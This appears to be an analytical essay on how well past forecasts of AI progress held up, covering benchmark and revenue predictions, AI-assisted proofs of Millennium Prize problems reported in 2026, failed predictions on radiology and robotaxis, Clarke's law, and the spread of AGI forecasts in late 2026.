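These forecasters were unusually bullish, and half of them expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. They still underestimated revenue by almost half. Many had assumed that revenue would keep growing two- or threefold a year, but it grew nearly fivefold. Those who expected such machines by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as well as those who expected them later, so accuracy about next year's scores is weak evidence of who is right about when such machines will arrive.

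Forecasters in the survey also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high. Their median forecast was 30%, and OpenAI did raise it. Forecasters had doubted that models could give real help to people with little training. But OpenAI adopted the high rating as a precaution, so the outcome depended on the company's caution as well as on what its models could do.

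### The Millennium Prize Problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute named seven unsolved problems and offered a million dollars for solving each. Mathematicians had solved one by 2025, when the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel how likely AI was to solve or substantially help solve another. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a median forecast of 60% by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81%, and another quarter gave less than 30%. *Wave 2* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) reports medians of 10% by 2027 and 20% by 2030.

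AI systems produced proofs for two of the problems within about 15 months. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, presented a proof that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down in a finite time. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), the company ran up to 10,000 copies of a model on all six remaining problems for about 88 hours. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, "We didn't expect it to solve any."

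On 20 November, Anthropic's mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the help of Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is a claim about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how closely mathematicians can estimate the number of primes below a given size. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes a proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians ran the proof through several checking programs and announced the day after its release that it was valid.

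A 60% chance by 2040 is compatible with success in 2026, so this outcome does not refute the panel. The forecasts for earlier dates are a better test, but they are harder to judge because the question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay institute does, which takes at least two years after publication. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that this rule led him to give only 2% for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The proofs of 2026 can't count before late 2028, so the 2027 question will almost certainly resolve as "no", and sceptics will score well on it.

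The remaining forecast is the 20% chance for 2030. A "yes" would be an ordinary miss, since events with a 20% chance happen one time in five. It would distinguish more sharply between the experts, favouring the top quarter, who gave at least 50%, over the bottom quarter, who gave at most 10%, by a likelihood ratio of five or more. A "yes" also requires a panel of mathematicians to agree that AI's contribution was important and probably could not have come about without AI. They may hesitate over the Riemann hypothesis, because other mathematicians are still reading a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI, but the fluid problem could still satisfy the rule.

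Forecasts made closer to the event reflect worse on the sceptics. In June 2026, three months before OpenAI's proof, *The million-dollar race to 'blow up' math's hardest equations* (Howlett, 2026) reported new results that cast doubt on AI's promise for fluid equations. Williams adds that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050, and that superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. Sceptics had been right over a shorter period. The Metaculus question *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, by clearthis and Caracoa, had a median forecast of 1% for a solution before July 2025.

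### Forecasts that ran too fast

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Hospitals still train and employ radiologists. Hinton was talking about reading scans, but radiologists also advise other doctors, perform procedures and take responsibility for the result, so a program that matches them on a set of images may still be unable to replace them.

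Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. At the end of 2024, Waymo's driverless cars provided 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. One forecaster, Mayland, expects the share for all companies to roughly double each year, reaching 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030. The median expert forecast for 2027 was 7.3%. Mayland suggests that other forecasters gave too little weight to regulation and to the work of expanding city by city, neither of which better software removes.

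AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) graded as misses four of five forecasts that had come due by September 2026: Hinton's on radiologists, Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei's that AI would soon write 90% of code. The one hit was a forecast that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. But the site chooses the most attention-getting predictions, and people who expect little from AI rarely make those. It also grades by date, so a forecast that comes true a year late counts the same as one that never does.

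These failures are consistent with the scored contests. A test has fixed questions and a developer can run it in an afternoon, while replacing drivers or doctors depends on law, money, trust and rare cases that no test includes. Prieto's results fit this pattern because forecasters underestimated benchmark results but not the other measures. The revenue figures for 2025 do not fit it, because people began paying for AI much faster than even enthusiasts had predicted.

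### Missing explanations and extended trends

The reasons panel members gave for their Millennium forecasts are the best evidence available on whether forecasters who argued that nobody knew how AI could do something did worse than those who extended a trend. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, those with high forecasts pointed to rapid gains on mathematical tests and to a remark in January 2025 by Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, that his company was close to solving one of the problems, within a year or a year and a half. OpenAI solved it 20 months later. Those with low forecasts often wrote that AI would need "entirely new architectures", or that pattern matching could not produce the necessary creativity.

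That second argument, from missing theory, failed here. Models found two deep new proofs even though nobody had explained how a language model could find one. But some forecasters who gave low numbers also cited the Clay institute's two-year rule, which was a good reason for a low number for 2027. Others noted that people had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years, so they were extending a trend too. The trend in AI's test scores turned out to be the better guide, but a forecaster following the rule "extend the trend" would still have had to choose between the two.

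The Cybench forecasts are similar but weaker evidence. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations forecasters gave and thought the median forecast was too low for two reasons. Many forecasters said only that the test was hard and did not extend the existing trend. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that would make their models look dangerous. On SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, some forecasters reasoned that scores usually climb quickly to the maximum once they start rising steeply, and guessed too high.

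The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* recalls a disagreement about when AI would match the best human forecasters. The forecaster Nate Silver said 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen said one or two. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, notes that people who extend lines on graphs had long expected it in 2026 or 2027. In 2025 the professional forecaster Robert de Neufville suspected that language models were the wrong tool for forecasting because they seemed poor at producing insights near the limits of human knowledge. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, withdrew the argument after models solved open problems in mathematics.

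People who extrapolated the trend in AI forecasting performance were nearly right. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question in a summer 2026 contest. That difference was far too small to be statistically significant, and the gap had been 20 points a year earlier. Four of the professionals still did better than every AI system.

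Trends seem to have been a better guide than missing explanations, but the evidence does not show how much better. The published analyses summarise forecasters' reasons without comparing how accurate the forecasters who gave each reason were, and many participants gave no reasons. The evidence comes almost entirely from 2021 to 2026, when AI was improving quickly and any method that predicted more progress would have looked good. In the 1960s, Simon extended a trend and was wrong, while Dreyfus, who saw no mechanism in the programs of the day, was right that progress would slow.

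### Clarke's law and famous errors

In 1962 the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke proposed that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when calling something possible, and very probably wrong when calling it impossible. His examples included astronomers who had dismissed flying machines and space travel. If this rule were reliable, such a scientist's claim that an AI capability is impossible would be evidence that it is possible.

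Examples of things scientists called impossible that later happened don't show how often such judgments are wrong. Suppose scientists have called 1,000 things impossible and ten of them later happened. A writer could fill a chapter with those ten, and it would be just as convincing if scientists had made only 20 such judgments, although the error rate would then be 50% instead of 1%. Nobody collects the correct judgments, such as rejections of perpetual motion machines.

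Both halves of the law are also easy to satisfy. One success refutes a claim that something is impossible, but failures can't refute a claim that it is possible unless the claim has a deadline. Leaving aside proofs, every case that gets settled therefore counts against the scientist who said "impossible", even if scientists are nearly always right to say it. To test the law, someone would have to list the statements before knowing the outcomes, as the forecasting tournaments do, and give each one a deadline. By that standard, eminent people have erred in both directions. Hinton was too optimistic about radiology, and the president of the Clay institute said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the Millennium problems.

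Some famous failed predictions were misread or misreported. Mortimer Taube appears in lists of them for writing in 1960 that machines cannot play chess any more than they can play football. He meant that playing a game involves seeing the board and enjoying it, as a person does. This is a doubtful claim about the word "play", but it doesn't deny that a machine could choose good moves. Among optimistic predictions, *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky in 1970 as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Muehlhauser found that Minsky had vehemently denied saying it, and that the article contained obvious mistakes, including the name "Ronald Turing". Minsky did write in 1967 that people would substantially solve the problem of artificial intelligence "within a generation", so he was still too optimistic by decades.

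### Forecasts in November 2026

People who follow AI closely still disagree widely. On 25 November Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%, according to the news site Digg. Legg uses the term to mean, roughly, a system that can do the mental tasks that people can typically do. In a 2011 interview with Kruel, Legg gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028, so the estimate has moved little in 15 years.

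In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel abandoned an earlier view that superintelligence was most of a decade away or more. Patel now expects AI to equal the best experts in every field by 2030, and AI's success in mathematics was a major reason for the change. In a debate Patel hosted later that month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a 20% chance that AI would rapidly improve itself beyond every human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for the automation of all work was 2040.

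Part of this spread comes from asking different questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. The same survey's median date for the full automation of human labour was 2116. Machines that outperform people at every task could presumably do every job, so some of the 69-year gap must come from the wording. Murphy and colleagues report that the 2025 expert panel gave a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. But a commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the panel, objects that the question asked what share of the panel would later choose each description, which is not the same as a probability.

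People also disagree about how much the mathematical results show. Williams suggests that the kind of intelligence that proved the Riemann hypothesis might not extend far beyond mathematics and programming. Training is easier in those fields because a computer can check the answers, which it can't do for much other work. Patel's change of mind depends on the assumption that the gains will spread to AI research and then to everything else. The record of past forecasts supports that assumption better for tests with clear answers than for whole occupations.

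Sarma and colleagues say that too few of the field's forecasts have resolved to show whose long-range judgement to trust. Legg's forecast, a 65% chance of minimal AGI before 2028, is one of the first that people will be able to check. An imaginary sceptic might give the same event 10%. If it happens, the likelihood ratio will be 6.5 in Legg's favour. If it does not, the ratio will be about 2.6 in the sceptic's favour, which is too little to settle which of them is the better forecaster.
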